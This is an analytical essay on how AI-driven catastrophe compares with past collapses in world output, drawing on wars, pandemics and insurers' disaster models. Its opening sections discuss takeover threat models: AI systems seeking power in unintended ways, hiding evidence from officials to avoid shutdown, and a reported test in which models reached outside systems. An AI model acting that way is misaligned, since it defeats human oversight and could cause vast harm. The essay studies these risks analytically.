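| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
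| 4. Some of them seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Much of the argument depends on the third premise, because developers would have little reason to release a dangerous system if they could build a safe one almost as easily. "Safe" here means that the system would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it met. The fourth premise is separate because a flawed system might never meet the conditions that trigger the flaw. The fifth allows for the possibility that people would notice the damage and stop it, which Carlsmith thought more likely than not.

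In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises' probabilities can have this effect. For example, raising the first and fourth to 75%, the second to 92%, and the third and fifth to 46% brings the total to just over 10%. This sensitivity is a reason not to read much into the exact figure. The total also covers only one route to catastrophe. The risk of gradual disempowerment through competition, in which every system does what its owner wants, would add to it.

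None of the six premises concerns world output. The closest measure is the 14% chance that the first four all hold, since the fourth involves $1 trillion of damage. But that is only 0.8% of a year's world output, so an event could satisfy the premise without causing a large fall. On Carlsmith's original figures, there is about an 8% chance of such damage without permanent disempowerment. An ordinary economic disaster, with survivors and a recovery, would fall within that 8%. The remaining 5%, which covers permanent disempowerment, could include worlds in which output soars.

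### What it would cost to switch AI off

People who suspected that AI systems were out of control could try to turn them off, and until recently that would have reduced output very little. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites a study of American adults in August 2024. It found that 40% used generative AI, but that this use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than 0.9%. If workers had suddenly lost these tools and gone back to their old methods, output would have fallen by less than 1%.

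The cost grows with adoption for two reasons: firms have more to lose, and they become less able to go back. Suppose AI raises output by a fraction g, and without AI firms can still produce a share r of what they made before they adopted it. Switching AI off then lowers output by

1 − r / (1 + g)

The figures below are hypothetical.

| Stage of adoption | What AI adds to output | Old output still possible without AI | Fall when AI stops |
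|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Middle | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Late | 50% | 60% | 60% |

In the late case the economy ends up much poorer than it was before AI. A hospital that lets AI read its scans trains fewer radiologists. A bank that uses AI to screen payments for fraud would have to stop the payments or accept the fraud if it lost the AI. Electricity grid operators who depend on AI to balance supply and demand may need spare power stations to run the grid safely by hand, and the owners may have closed those stations. These failures would make one another worse, because the hospital and the bank both need the grid. Critch and Russell compare the danger to that facing ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest other food, and end up protecting the trees.

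The table gives the loss while AI stays off. In the middle case, a four-week shutdown would reduce a year's output by about 1.4%, and a year-long one by 18%. People may need to switch off only some systems. In an alternative ending to *AI 2027*, the company shuts down Agent-4 and restarts older models to continue the work. That limits the loss if the older models can do the job and are trustworthy, which they won't be if they share the same flaw. Most businesses that use AI rely on the same few providers, so switching off even one provider's models could disrupt a large part of the economy.

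Officials also have more reason to delay a shutdown if it would be costly. Suppose they are weighing a year-long shutdown against a disaster that would cost three years' output. Counting output alone, the shutdown is worthwhile if they think the chance of disaster is above 0.3% in the early case, 6% in the middle case and 20% in the late case. So as AI spreads, officials need stronger evidence to justify stopping it, and a clever enough system might hide that evidence. A country that stopped alone would also lose output while its rivals carried on.

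Stix and colleagues expect societies to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. They point out that an ordinary malfunction could trigger this even if developers had learned to give AI the right goals. They mainly recommend giving each system only the access and permissions its task requires. That would also limit how much work stops when somebody turns a system off.

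### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they clearly raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

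If they are right, the timetable in *AI 2027* is impossible, since no government or army would reorganise itself around a new system within months. They also reject the reasoning behind Carlsmith's third premise. Organisations try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so one that broke rules or took instructions too literally would fail early. A system might behave well only until it had power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem, and say developers can test for it with AI's help. They also suggest safeguards used in existing industries: fail-safes that return a faulty system to a safe state, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit, and designs that make a system's actions reversible.

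Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter, so the term doesn't imply that the risk is small. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and better measurements later resolved the question.

Slow adoption is a good objection to a sudden takeover but a weak one to gradual disempowerment, which never depended on speed. The disagreement about gradual disempowerment is over whether people will stay in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, because badly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to eliminate those jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person must approve every decision, the person tends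 to become a rubber stamp or the company loses to a less safe competitor. They rely instead on monitoring, audits and regulation.

Slow adoption does not keep the cost of switching AI off low forever. Electricity took decades to spread, and today no country could do without it. Slow adoption gives people time to build backups and keep old skills alive, but they have to use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, though it matters a great deal in *AI 2027*. They accept that if one company's AI controlled nearly every consumer device, its failure could be catastrophic.

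The journalist Derek Thompson accepted half of their case in 2026. He noted that American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. But he thought AI's risks in hacking and biology were abnormal, because new models develop dangerous abilities that their developers don't foresee.

Those economic figures can't show whether a loss of control is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor predict ordinary growth and low unemployment, but *AI 2027* also has unemployment within its usual range in late 2027. The two forecasts diverge only later, when *AI 2027* alone predicts an enormous boom. If the boom never came, *AI 2027* would be wrong about speed, but if it did, GDP alone could not distinguish a safe success from the years before a takeover. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan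 and Kapoor call it strange that disappointment with one new model, GPT-5, moved people towards their view.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another 2026 reply, by oliviahelens, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the essay's argument is wrong. The July 2026 test in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's live systems is better evidence against it, because it shows that a leading developer's safeguards can fail, though not that such a failure would spread until no one could stop it.

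Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Nor would it protect against an AI system that broke into computers on its own. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They would rather fund better defences than restrict which models companies can release, partly because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Defences that let a hospital or a grid keep working through an attack could also help it through a shutdown. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build such defences.

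## What past disasters did to output

AI has not yet caused a fall in world output, so the evidence on how far output can fall comes from wars, financial crises and epidemics. If the available estimates are right, world output has fallen by 10% or more only twice since 1870, in the Great Depression and at the end of the Second World War. Output per person has fallen that much in individual countries more than 150 times.

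### World falls since 1870

The World Bank's *How deep will the COVID-19 recession be?* (2020) lists 14 global recessions between 1870 and 2020, meaning periods of one or more years in which world output per person fell. Total output fell in nine of them.

*The Great Depression*, an open textbook from CCCOnline, puts the fall in world output between 1929 and 1932 at about 15%. Few governments measured national output then, so economists have had to reconstruct it, and the true figure could easily be a few points higher or lower. According to the World Bank, the economies of about 85% of countries were shrinking at the worst point. The data company Statista reports that the Soviet Union, which was little involved in foreign trade or lending, kept growing. Recovery took most of a decade. By 1937 or 1938, most of the European countries that Statista covers had passed their earlier level of industrial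 output.

The World Bank estimates that output fell by 13.8% in 1945–46, according to InDaily's *World Bank warns of extreme poverty in biggest crash since 1940s* (2020). That counts as a catastrophic fall, but the bank attributes the sharp drop in 1946 to the return to a peacetime economy. Governments stopped ordering tanks and aircraft, which had counted towards GDP. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) reports that American output per person fell by 16% after the war, while consumer spending per person hardly changed.

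None of the years from 1939 to 1944 is on the World Bank's list of global recessions, although the war was wrecking whole economies. Arms production in countries such as the United States probably made up for losses elsewhere. In Britain, output per person rose slightly during both world wars while consumer spending fell by 17%. World output is therefore a poor guide to how people fare in a total war.

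The World Bank also puts 1914 among the three deepest world recessions, though InDaily's account of the bank's findings names the period after the First World War instead. The war makes it hard to tell how much damage the 1918 influenza did. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2022), in *Macroeconomics of the Great Influenza Pandemic, 1918–1920*, tried to separate the two using yearly deaths from each. They estimate that the flu killed 40 million people, or 2.1% of the world's population, and lowered GDP by 6% and consumption by 8% in the typical country. Marketplace (2009) reported that Barro and Ursúa had called the pandemic the fourth-worst global economic event since 1870 and blamed it for 13 of the 158 national depressions they had found by then. The World Bank is more cautious and attributes the recession of 1917–21 partly to the flu and partly to the end of the war and its aftermath.

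The two global recessions of this century were much shallower. In 2009 world output fell by 1.8% according to the World Bank and by less than 1% according to CCCOnline. The figures probably differ because the sources weight countries differently. Developing Asia kept growing that year, and it counts for more at purchasing power parity. The choice of weights can also change when a recession reaches its low point. Finance & Development (2009), an IMF magazine, puts the low point of the 1991 recession in 1993 when it uses market exchange rates instead of purchasing power parity.

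In June 2020, during the pandemic, the World Bank forecast that output per person would fall by 6.2% that year, which overestimated the fall by more than half. The actual fall was nearly 4%, according to the bank's *Global recovery* (2026), which means that total output fell by about 3%.

The 2020 recession was deeper than the 2009 one but did less lasting damage. In 2025 world output per person was about 1% below its pre-pandemic trend, whereas five years after the 2009 recession the gap was about six times as large. If the gap changed steadily over each five-year period, the world lost roughly a third of a year's output between 2009 and 2014 and a fifth between 2020 and 2025. Part of the difference arises because the trend before 2009 included the boom that ended in the financial crisis. Despite the small gap in the world average, people in more than a quarter of developing economies were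 still poorer in 2025 than in 2019.

| Disaster | Fall in world output | Time to the bottom | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the First World War, 1914 | More than 6% per person | 1 year | Another world recession in 1917–21 |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 6% in the typical country | Up to 3 years | World recession until 1921 |
| Great Depression, 1929–32 | About 15% | 3 years | Much of European industry recovered by 1937–38 |
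| End of the Second World War, 1945–46 | 13.8% | 2 years | No further world recession until 1975 |
| Financial crisis, 2009 | 1.8%, or less than 1% | 1 year | About 6% below trend after five years |
| Covid, 2020 | About 3% | 1 year | About 1% below trend after five years |

### Barro and Ursúa's national disasters

There have been too few worldwide disasters to say much about how often they happen or how bad they get. Barro and Ursúa had many more cases because they studied individual countries. To explain why shares have earned so much more than government bills, they assembled yearly records of output per person in 36 countries and consumer spending per person in 24. Most of the records start in the 19th century, and the analysis runs from 1870 to 2006.

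They found 152 falls in output of at least 10% from peak to trough. These falls averaged 21% and took an average of 3.5 years to reach the bottom. The 95 falls in consumer spending were about the same size and length.

The output records cover 4,653 country-years, of which 530 were in a disaster and 4,123 were normal. Dividing the 152 disasters by the 4,123 normal years gives 3.7%, so a country in normal times had roughly a 1 in 27 chance of entering a disaster in any year. Once in a disaster, it had a 29% chance each year of reaching the end of the fall (152 divided by 530). If the threshold for a disaster is a 15% fall in output instead of 10%, the chance of entering one drops to 1.9% a year.

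Errors in the data bias these figures in both directions. Old statistics are noisy, and some falls only reversed an unusual boom. When Barro and Ursúa smoothed the records so that mainly lasting falls remained, the number of disasters dropped from 152 to 70. But governments tend to stop collecting statistics in the worst crises. Barro and Ursúa left Malaysia and Singapore out of their calculations because the figures for the Second World War are missing. An earlier compiler had filled such gaps with guesses, for example by assuming Belgium's output moved in step with France's during both world wars.

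The probability of a disaster has also changed over time. After the Second World War, the 21 richer countries in the study had only six disasters, the two largest being the American and British declines that followed the war. The other countries had 24, including some during Latin America's debt crisis in the 1980s. Using the 3.7% figure as a forecast means assuming that the calm in rich countries was partly luck. Barro and Ursúa argue something close to this for the United States, whose few disasters they consider too small a sample to learn from.

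Their full list of falls in output covers 39 countries, including three that they left out of the main calculations. It shows how fast disasters thin out as they get larger, and how far the worst ones depended on war:

| Fall in output per person | Number of falls | During the periods of the two world wars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 169 | 52 |
| 20% or more | 65 | 28 |
| 30% or more | 31 | 18 |
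| 40% or more | 16 | 14 |
| 50% or more | 8 | 8 |

(Mexico's fall in the Depression appears as 31% in one of their tables and 26% in another, so the third row may be one too high.)

The Second World War accounts for all eight falls in output per person of 50% or more. The largest was in Germany, where output per person in 1946 was 74% below its peak. No financial crisis came close to this. The worst falls of the Depression were about 40%, in Singapore and Uruguay.

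### How much countries recovered

A peak-to-trough figure doesn't show whether a country later caught up with the path it would have followed without the disaster. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2013), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, estimated how far 24 countries recovered, using more than 100 years of data. In their model, a disaster can unfold over several years and have both temporary and permanent effects. They found that countries later regained roughly half of the lost consumption. An earlier version of the paper put the average fall at about 30% and the time to the bottom at six years, a deeper and slower fall than in Barro and Ursúa's simple count.

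Suppose consumption falls by 30% and half of the fall is permanent, so consumption ends up 15% below its old path. If that path was rising by 2% a year, the average growth rate in Barro and Ursúa's data, consumption could pass its previous peak after about eight years. People would feel that they had recovered, but consumption would still be 15% lower every year than it would have been without the disaster.

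*Recovery from economic disasters* finds a worse outcome for the first decades and a better one for the very long run. On average, the output loss rises above 26% in the first few years, stays above 20% for as long as 20 years, and disappears only after more than 50. One study measures consumption and the other output, and in a record of little more than a century, a loss that takes 50 years to fade is hard to distinguish from a permanent one. In both studies, most of the total loss comes after the low point. A 20% gap that lasts 20 years adds up to four years' output, several times what a country loses during the fall.

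Since 1960, world output has recovered faster than this, but from much smaller falls. The Second World War is the better comparison for a catastrophe, and its aftermath varied enormously depending on what victors and lenders decided to do.

### Why the world has fallen less than its countries

Barro and Ursúa's list has 31 national falls in output of 30% or more. World output has never fallen that far, and it fell by 10% or more only twice in 156 years. The raw counts exaggerate the contrast because the national count pools 39 countries. Any one country had about a 0.6% chance a year of a fall of 30% or more. It is fairer to compare falls of the same size. A country in normal times had a 3.7% chance a year of entering a fall of 10% or more, compared with a rate of 1.3% a year for the world.

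The main reason is that most shocks were local. If output falls by 30% in a country that produces 3% of the world's output, the world total drops by 0.9%, which is less than it gains from growth in an ordinary year. In a far more terrible example from *Apocalypse Next* (Davies, 2024), diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed most of the indigenous population and left the Old World untouched.

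Countries outside the disaster could also help. In the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, South Koreans cut their consumption by 14%, but output per person fell by only 8%. Foreigners kept buying Korean goods, and the IMF and foreign governments lent the country money. This help is least reliable in wartime. Barro and Ursúa point out that countries at war usually can't borrow abroad, even in a local war, so they depend on allies to send supplies. The United States was able to supply Britain and the Soviet Union because no army was fighting on its mainland.

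Disasters have tended to strike many countries at once, though. About 11% of the country-years in Barro and Ursúa's main sample fell within a disaster. If disasters had struck each country independently, the chance of a third of the 36 countries being in one in any given year would have been less than 1 in 2,000. Yet in each of the two world wars, and again in the Depression, more than half of the countries on their full list had a disaster. War, trade and finance spread the damage between countries, so having many separate economies has not always protected world output.

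An attack on one country's power grid, or a strike on a data centre, would leave the rest of the world able to send equipment and money. Other AI-linked triggers would not:

- a flaw in, or an attack on, software or an AI model that firms in most countries use
- a pandemic, especially one that an attacker released in several cities at once
- a war between great powers that went nuclear or cut off the supply of advanced chips
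- a loss of control that led governments everywhere to switch AI systems off

If such a trigger struck the largest economies together, it could cut world output by more than 10% without being unusually severe in any of them. The four largest produce about half of world output, so a 21% fall in each, the average in Barro and Ursúa's data, would be enough even if output elsewhere held steady. In the Second World War, by contrast, German and Japanese output collapsed while American output boomed.

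Covid is the main evidence that a shock can hit most countries at once without causing a catastrophic fall in world output. Output per person fell in close to 90% of countries in 2020, compared with 60% in 2009, but total world output fell by only about 3%. Factories, farms and ports mostly kept working, and rich countries' governments spent heavily to support incomes. A shock that reaches every country removes outside help, but how far output falls still depends on how much production stops in each country. Power and payment systems kept running during Covid, but a successful attack on shared software might stop them.

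### The Black Death

Deaths on a large enough scale can lower total output and raise output per survivor. The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed perhaps a third to a half of the population within a few years, but it left fields, tools and buildings intact. The survivors had more land each and could abandon the poorest plots. In England, wages rose over the following decades, although Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold them down.

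A standard formula shows how this works. Let output depend on labour L and on land and tools K:

Y = L^0.6 × K^0.4

If 40% of workers die and capital stays the same, total output falls to 0.6^0.6, or 74%, of its earlier level. Output per surviving worker rises 23% because the number of workers falls by more than output does. Output per person can therefore rise even when total output falls catastrophically.

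The formula leaves out fear, illness and disorder, which matter most in the first years. For the 1918 influenza, which killed 2.1% of people, it predicts a 1.3% drop in total output and a small rise in output per survivor. Barro and colleagues found a 6% fall in GDP, so most of the loss must have come from something other than workers' deaths.

Survivors today would also probably not gain as medieval peasants did. Those peasants already had the skills to farm the extra land. A modern country that lost 40% of its people might not have enough engineers to run its grid or enough customers to keep a chip plant open, and its machines would be worth little without them. Land now contributes little to rich countries' output, so inheriting more of it would not help much.

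Davies classes the Black Death and global nuclear war as "terminal" disasters, and a world war fought with conventional weapons, a global depression and covid as milder, "endurable" ones. If these disasters were ranked by how much they reduced output per survivor, the Black Death would be the least severe.

### How far the record reaches

On these estimates, no war, financial crisis or epidemic since 1870 has lowered world output by much more than 15%, though the period includes two world wars and a flu that killed one person in fifty. Anyone who predicts that a cyber attack would cut world output by 30% is therefore predicting a fall about twice as large as the Depression's, and should explain which part of the attack would do more damage than those events did.

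The record is much less informative about likelihood. World output has fallen by 10% or more twice in the 156 years since 1870, and one of those falls was largely due to the end of arms production. Even if the annual chance of such a fall had stayed constant, two cases would be consistent with anything from about 0.2% to 4.6%.

Future falls in output could exceed the largest on record. *Disasters Everywhere*, by Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, shows that growth in advanced economies is "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme years are far more common than a bell curve would predict. Barro and Ursúa found that the sizes of the disasters in their data roughly follow a power law, in which very large cases are rare but still likely enough to matter. With data like these, a longer record tends to include a new worst case. Someone who had studied only the years before 1914 would have seen national falls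 of up to 42% and been badly unprepared for the larger ones of the 1940s.

The economies in the historical record also relied less on shared software than today's do. In 1929 a bank failure in New York could ruin a factory in Vienna, but it couldn't stop the factory's machines from working. No country in Barro and Ursúa's data ran its power, payments and hospitals on software from a few shared suppliers, and the data end in 2006, before most firms had moved their work to other companies' computers. We therefore can't use the historical rate of disasters to estimate how often such systems fail together, or for how long.

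Historians would find no past human extinction whether the risk had been tiny or substantial, because nobody would have survived to record one.

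## Models of a cyber attack, a pandemic and a war

No cyber attack has ever stopped the world's payments and no war has cut off its supply of advanced chips, so estimates of what either would cost have to come from models. Insurers, economists and governments have modelled several disasters that AI might help to cause. They assume that the disaster happens, whatever its cause, and estimate its effect on output, so none of their figures is an estimate of AI risk. The results help in judging how large a shock AI would have to cause, or how much it would have to enlarge one, before world output fell sharply.

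### How the Lloyd's and Cambridge model works

The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a university research group, have published a series of disaster scenarios since 2023. The series covers 107 countries and 277 cities, according to Lloyd's *Building global resilience against systemic risk*.

The researchers start with a five-year baseline forecast of GDP, then apply a shock at three levels of severity, called "major" (the mildest), "severe" and "extreme". A country's loss depends on how exposed it is and how quickly it could recover. For disasters that spread across borders, the researchers add up the countries' losses over the five years to get a world total. They also give each level a probability, which they use to calculate an average loss, according to the Lloyd's notes on method.

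For an attack on a major payments system, Lloyd's (2023) gave these figures:

| Severity | Output loss over five years | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (implied by the average) | 0.50% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% |
| Average, weighted by probability | $3.5 trillion | 3.94% for all three together |

The $3.5 trillion in the headlines is much closer to the mildest case than to the worst because the mildest case accounts for 84% of the total probability. The expected loss, which is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability, is $140 billion.

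Lloyd's gives a major attack a 3.32% chance of happening in the next five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, and these can't both be right. A 1-in-30-year event has about a 16% chance of happening within five years, while a 3.32% chance over five years means roughly once in 150 years. The glossary doesn't resolve this, because it defines probability over five years but gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss.

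### The payments attack

In the scenario, attackers hide malicious code in a routine update to software that financial firms use to confirm transactions. The update reaches tens of thousands of networks at once. Customers can't pay, banks can't clear payments, and banks stop lending to one another. The attackers also scramble data and divert money to their own accounts. Investigators take months to find all the damage.

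Lloyd's gives the loss as a share of world output for its pandemic and war scenarios, but not for the payments attack. Those shares imply a five-year baseline of about $655 trillion. On that baseline, the average payments attack would cost 0.5% of five years' output, and the extreme one 2.4%. Lloyd's published the payments scenario a year before the other two, so its baseline may have been smaller. Even a baseline a fifth smaller would raise the average loss only to about 0.7%.

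If the whole $3.5 trillion loss came in a single year in which world output would otherwise have grown by 3.1% from its 2025 level, output would end the year almost exactly where it started. An average attack would therefore cancel a year's growth at most, and would not cause even a large fall. The extreme attack would cause a catastrophic fall only if nearly all of its $16 trillion loss came in the first year. That is unlikely under the model's assumptions, because Lloyd's' *Counting the economic cost* puts the worst damage in year one but full recovery only by year three. If 60% of the loss came in the first year, output would fall by about 5%.

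There are good reasons to doubt that attackers could do even this much. Lloyd's points out that most payments companies write their own software and share few components, keep sensitive data in separate systems, and deal with outages and corrupted data every day. It also concedes that there are few precedents for estimating the cost or the probability. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that the scenario requires several unprecedented attacks to succeed at once. The British government's risk register gives even an attack on a single financial network only a "remote chance".

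The result also depends heavily on which attack the modellers choose. *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy*, published by Lloyd's in 2017, estimated a loss of $53 billion from a hack that took down a cloud provider and $28.7 billion from attacks on widely used operating systems. The 2023 average is 66 times the larger figure. More businesses depend on payments than on any one cloud provider, and the later model probably counts more of the indirect loss. Lloyd's has a commercial interest in the subject, since its market handles over a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums, but that wouldn't explain the difference between two of its own estimates.

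If AI doubled the probability of all three attacks and changed nothing else, the expected loss would rise by $140 billion, or 0.02% of five years' output. The loss would rise more, to seven times its original size, if AI let the same attackers do extreme damage instead of major damage. Running several difficult attacks at once is the kind of work that AI makes easier.

### A pandemic and a war between superpowers

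The other two scenarios are about four times as costly on average:

| Scenario | Average loss over five years | Share of five years' output | Range | Range as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments attack | $3.5 trillion | 0.5% | $2.2–16 trillion | 0.3–2.4% |
| Pandemic | $13.6 trillion | 2.1% | $7.3–41.7 trillion | 1.1–6.4% |
| War between superpowers | $14.5 trillion | 2.2% | $7.8–50 trillion | 1.2–7.6% |

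Lloyd's (2024) based its pandemic model on earlier pandemics, covid data and expert judgement. It attributes most of the loss to local lockdowns and travel restrictions. Goolsbee and Syverson's phone data suggest that fear of infection would keep many customers at home even without these measures. The calculation is the same for a natural or a deliberate outbreak, so it leaves out the fear that an attacker might strike again.

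The World Bank's figures suggest that covid cost the world about a fifth of a year's output between 2020 and 2025. That is 4% of five years' output, nearly twice the average in the Lloyd's scenario, and the scenario's extreme case is only about 1.6 times as bad as covid. There is little reason to expect a much deadlier disease, the kind that people who worry about AI and biology have in mind, to stay within that limit. The loss could be well above it if workers who run power stations and deliver food stayed at home.

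In the war scenario, a superpower invades a major economy, another superpower opposes it, and sanctions and blocked shipping routes split world trade. The war lasts one, two or three years, depending on severity. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* estimates that in the worst case, output still hasn't returned to its baseline after five years. If a third of the $50 trillion loss in that case fell in the first year, world output would drop by a catastrophic 11% or so. Neutral countries might gain for a while by replacing suppliers on either side. Greater China would lose the most in the average case ($4.8 trillion), and Europe could lose up to $3.4 trillion.

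Dividing each expected loss by the average loss gives the probability that the modellers must have used, about 3% for the pandemic and 10% for the war. The uncertainty over the period matters a great deal. If 10% is a yearly figure, the chance of a war between superpowers within five years is about 40%, which few people would believe. A yearly figure looks more reasonable for pandemics, because two (the 1918 influenza and covid) have done damage on this scale in a little over a century.

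The researchers based the war probability on how many wars of each size have happened since 1947. A war between two superpowers is at the top of their six-level scale, and no full-scale one has happened in that time. The 10% must therefore rest partly on judgement or on extrapolation from smaller wars, and it deserves much less confidence than a rate based on many cases.

### Bloomberg's model of a war over Taiwan

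There are more detailed models of a war over Taiwan because of the island's chip factories. In a February 2026 report republished by Insurance Journal (2026), Bloomberg Economics estimated that if China invaded and the United States intervened, world output would be $10.6 trillion, or 9.6%, lower in the first year. A year-long blockade without a war would lower output by 5.3%, and a further rise in tension would lower it by 0.2%. Bloomberg's 2024 estimate for a war was 10.2%.

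The model mainly traces the effects of a chip shortage through the economy. Losing Taiwan's factories removes 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (those that do the processing in phones, computers and data centres) and 31% for less advanced ones. In a war, China also stops its exports, which removes another 32% of the less advanced chips, and shipping problems disrupt the remaining plants. Bloomberg assumes that industries that use chips directly cut production in line with the shortage. Outside China, output of advanced electronics falls by 75% and output of cars, machinery and similar goods by 65%. China keeps its own chips, so its manufacturers' output falls by only 30%.

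These industries account for 5.3% of world output. If they lost 60% of their production on average, the direct loss would be about 3% of world output, a third of Bloomberg's total. The rest comes from three other effects:

- Suppliers lose customers. Bloomberg follows these losses with OECD tables of what each industry buys from the others.
- Trade between the United States and China stops, American allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and ports across East Asia lose capacity. Where an industry suffers both a chip shortage and a loss of exports, the model counts only the larger, to avoid counting the same lost production twice.
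- Financial uncertainty jumps by about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Bloomberg expects South Korea's output to fall by 23%. Chips appear to account for 15.5 percentage points of that, trade for 6 and finance for 1.5, based on the breakdown in Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Japan would lose 14.7%, China 11%, the European Union 10.9% and the United States 6.6%.

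Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage than Strait* (2026) says a war would make the world economy "shrink by nearly 10 per cent". But models of this kind normally measure losses against what output would otherwise have been. If output would have grown by 3.1%, a 9.6% loss would leave it 6.8% below its previous peak. That fall would be more than twice as deep as the one in 2020, but not catastrophic.

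Based on other modern wars, Bloomberg assumes that Taiwan's own output falls by 40%. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which covers 60 countries over 150 years, finds that a war of average intensity lowers output by only close to 10% in the country where it is fought. But Taiwan produces less than 1% of world output, so using this lower figure would reduce the estimated world loss by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the estimate depends far more on the assumptions about chips.

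### Why the Taiwan estimates differ tenfold

Other estimates are much lower. In May 2023 Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, told senators that an invasion that stopped production at TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, would cost the world between $600 billion and $1 trillion a year for the first few years. She called this a "general estimate", Reuters reported. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research group in Sydney, put the first-year cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output, according to the Taipei Times (2023). That is about half of Bloomberg's figure for a blockade.

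The last column below shows what would happen to world output if it would otherwise have grown by 3.1%.

| Estimate | What happens | Loss in the first year | Change from the previous peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg (2026) | Tension rises | 0.2% | +2.9% |
| Haines (2023) | TSMC stops producing | $0.6–1 trillion, or 0.5–0.8% | About +2.5% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace (2023) | Blockade | 2.8% | +0.2% |
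| Bloomberg (2026) | Year-long blockade | 5.3% | −2.4% |
| Bloomberg (2026) | War between China and the United States | 9.6% | −6.8% |
| Bloomberg (2026), worst case | War, and all production that needs chips stops | More than 15% | −12% or worse |

Much of the gap between the top and bottom of this table is because the estimates cover different events. Haines's estimate covers the output of one company. Bloomberg's estimate for a war adds the loss of Chinese chips, the end of trade between the two largest economies, closed ports and frightened investors. The Institute for Economics and Peace also estimates about $10 trillion for a full conflict, according to Vision of Humanity, so the two organisations' estimates differ more for a blockade than for a war.

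The main uncertainty within Bloomberg's own model is how easily manufacturers could replace the missing chips. The model treats chips as what supply-chain experts call a "golden screw", a part without which a factory can't finish its product. In effect, it assumes an elasticity of substitution near zero in the industries that use chips directly. In the worst case in the table, every product needs at least one chip that only Taiwan makes, so production in these industries stops. The 2024 version of that case cut world output by 14%, compared with 10.2% for an ordinary war (The Columbian, *Xi Biden and the 10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*).

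During the 2021 chip shortage, car production fell by about 13% across Europe, nearly 20% in Germany and more than 25% in Italy, according to Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*. Carmakers evidently couldn't find substitutes within months. The world economy still grew strongly as it recovered from covid, so a chip shortage that mainly hits one industry is survivable. But no major chip-producing country stopped production in 2021. Chatham House says that a company that changes its chip supplier may have to rewrite its software and have its product recertified, and that building alternative factories would take decades.

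The estimates could be substantially lower if the conflict were shorter. Bloomberg assumes for simplicity that both the war and the blockade last a year, though it considers a few months plausible for a war and expects a blockade to end much sooner. Greitens, Cooper and colleagues (2026) assume that the major war in *If China Attacks Taiwan* lasts several months. A short blockade that left the factories intact might reduce output by only a fraction of 5.3%. But if a short war destroyed them, it would keep reducing output long after the fighting ended, and a first-year figure leaves out those later losses.

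Rhodium's own estimate, that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, often appears alongside these figures, but Rhodium says plainly that it is not estimating lost GDP. The estimate consists mainly of $1.6 trillion of company revenue, $565 billion of trade with Taiwan and $270 billion of trade with China. Revenue includes the cost of parts that a company buys from others, so it is larger than the company's contribution to GDP. On the other hand, Rhodium leaves out sanctions, military escalation and the effects on companies further along the supply chain.

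Bloomberg says its model omits several things that would make a war worse. China could stop exporting the minerals and magnets that other countries' factories need. AI investment could also collapse, which lowers world output by 1.1% in the IMF's scenario. Bloomberg also assumes that neither side strikes the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. These two assumptions matter most, because a war that broke them would be a different kind of disaster.

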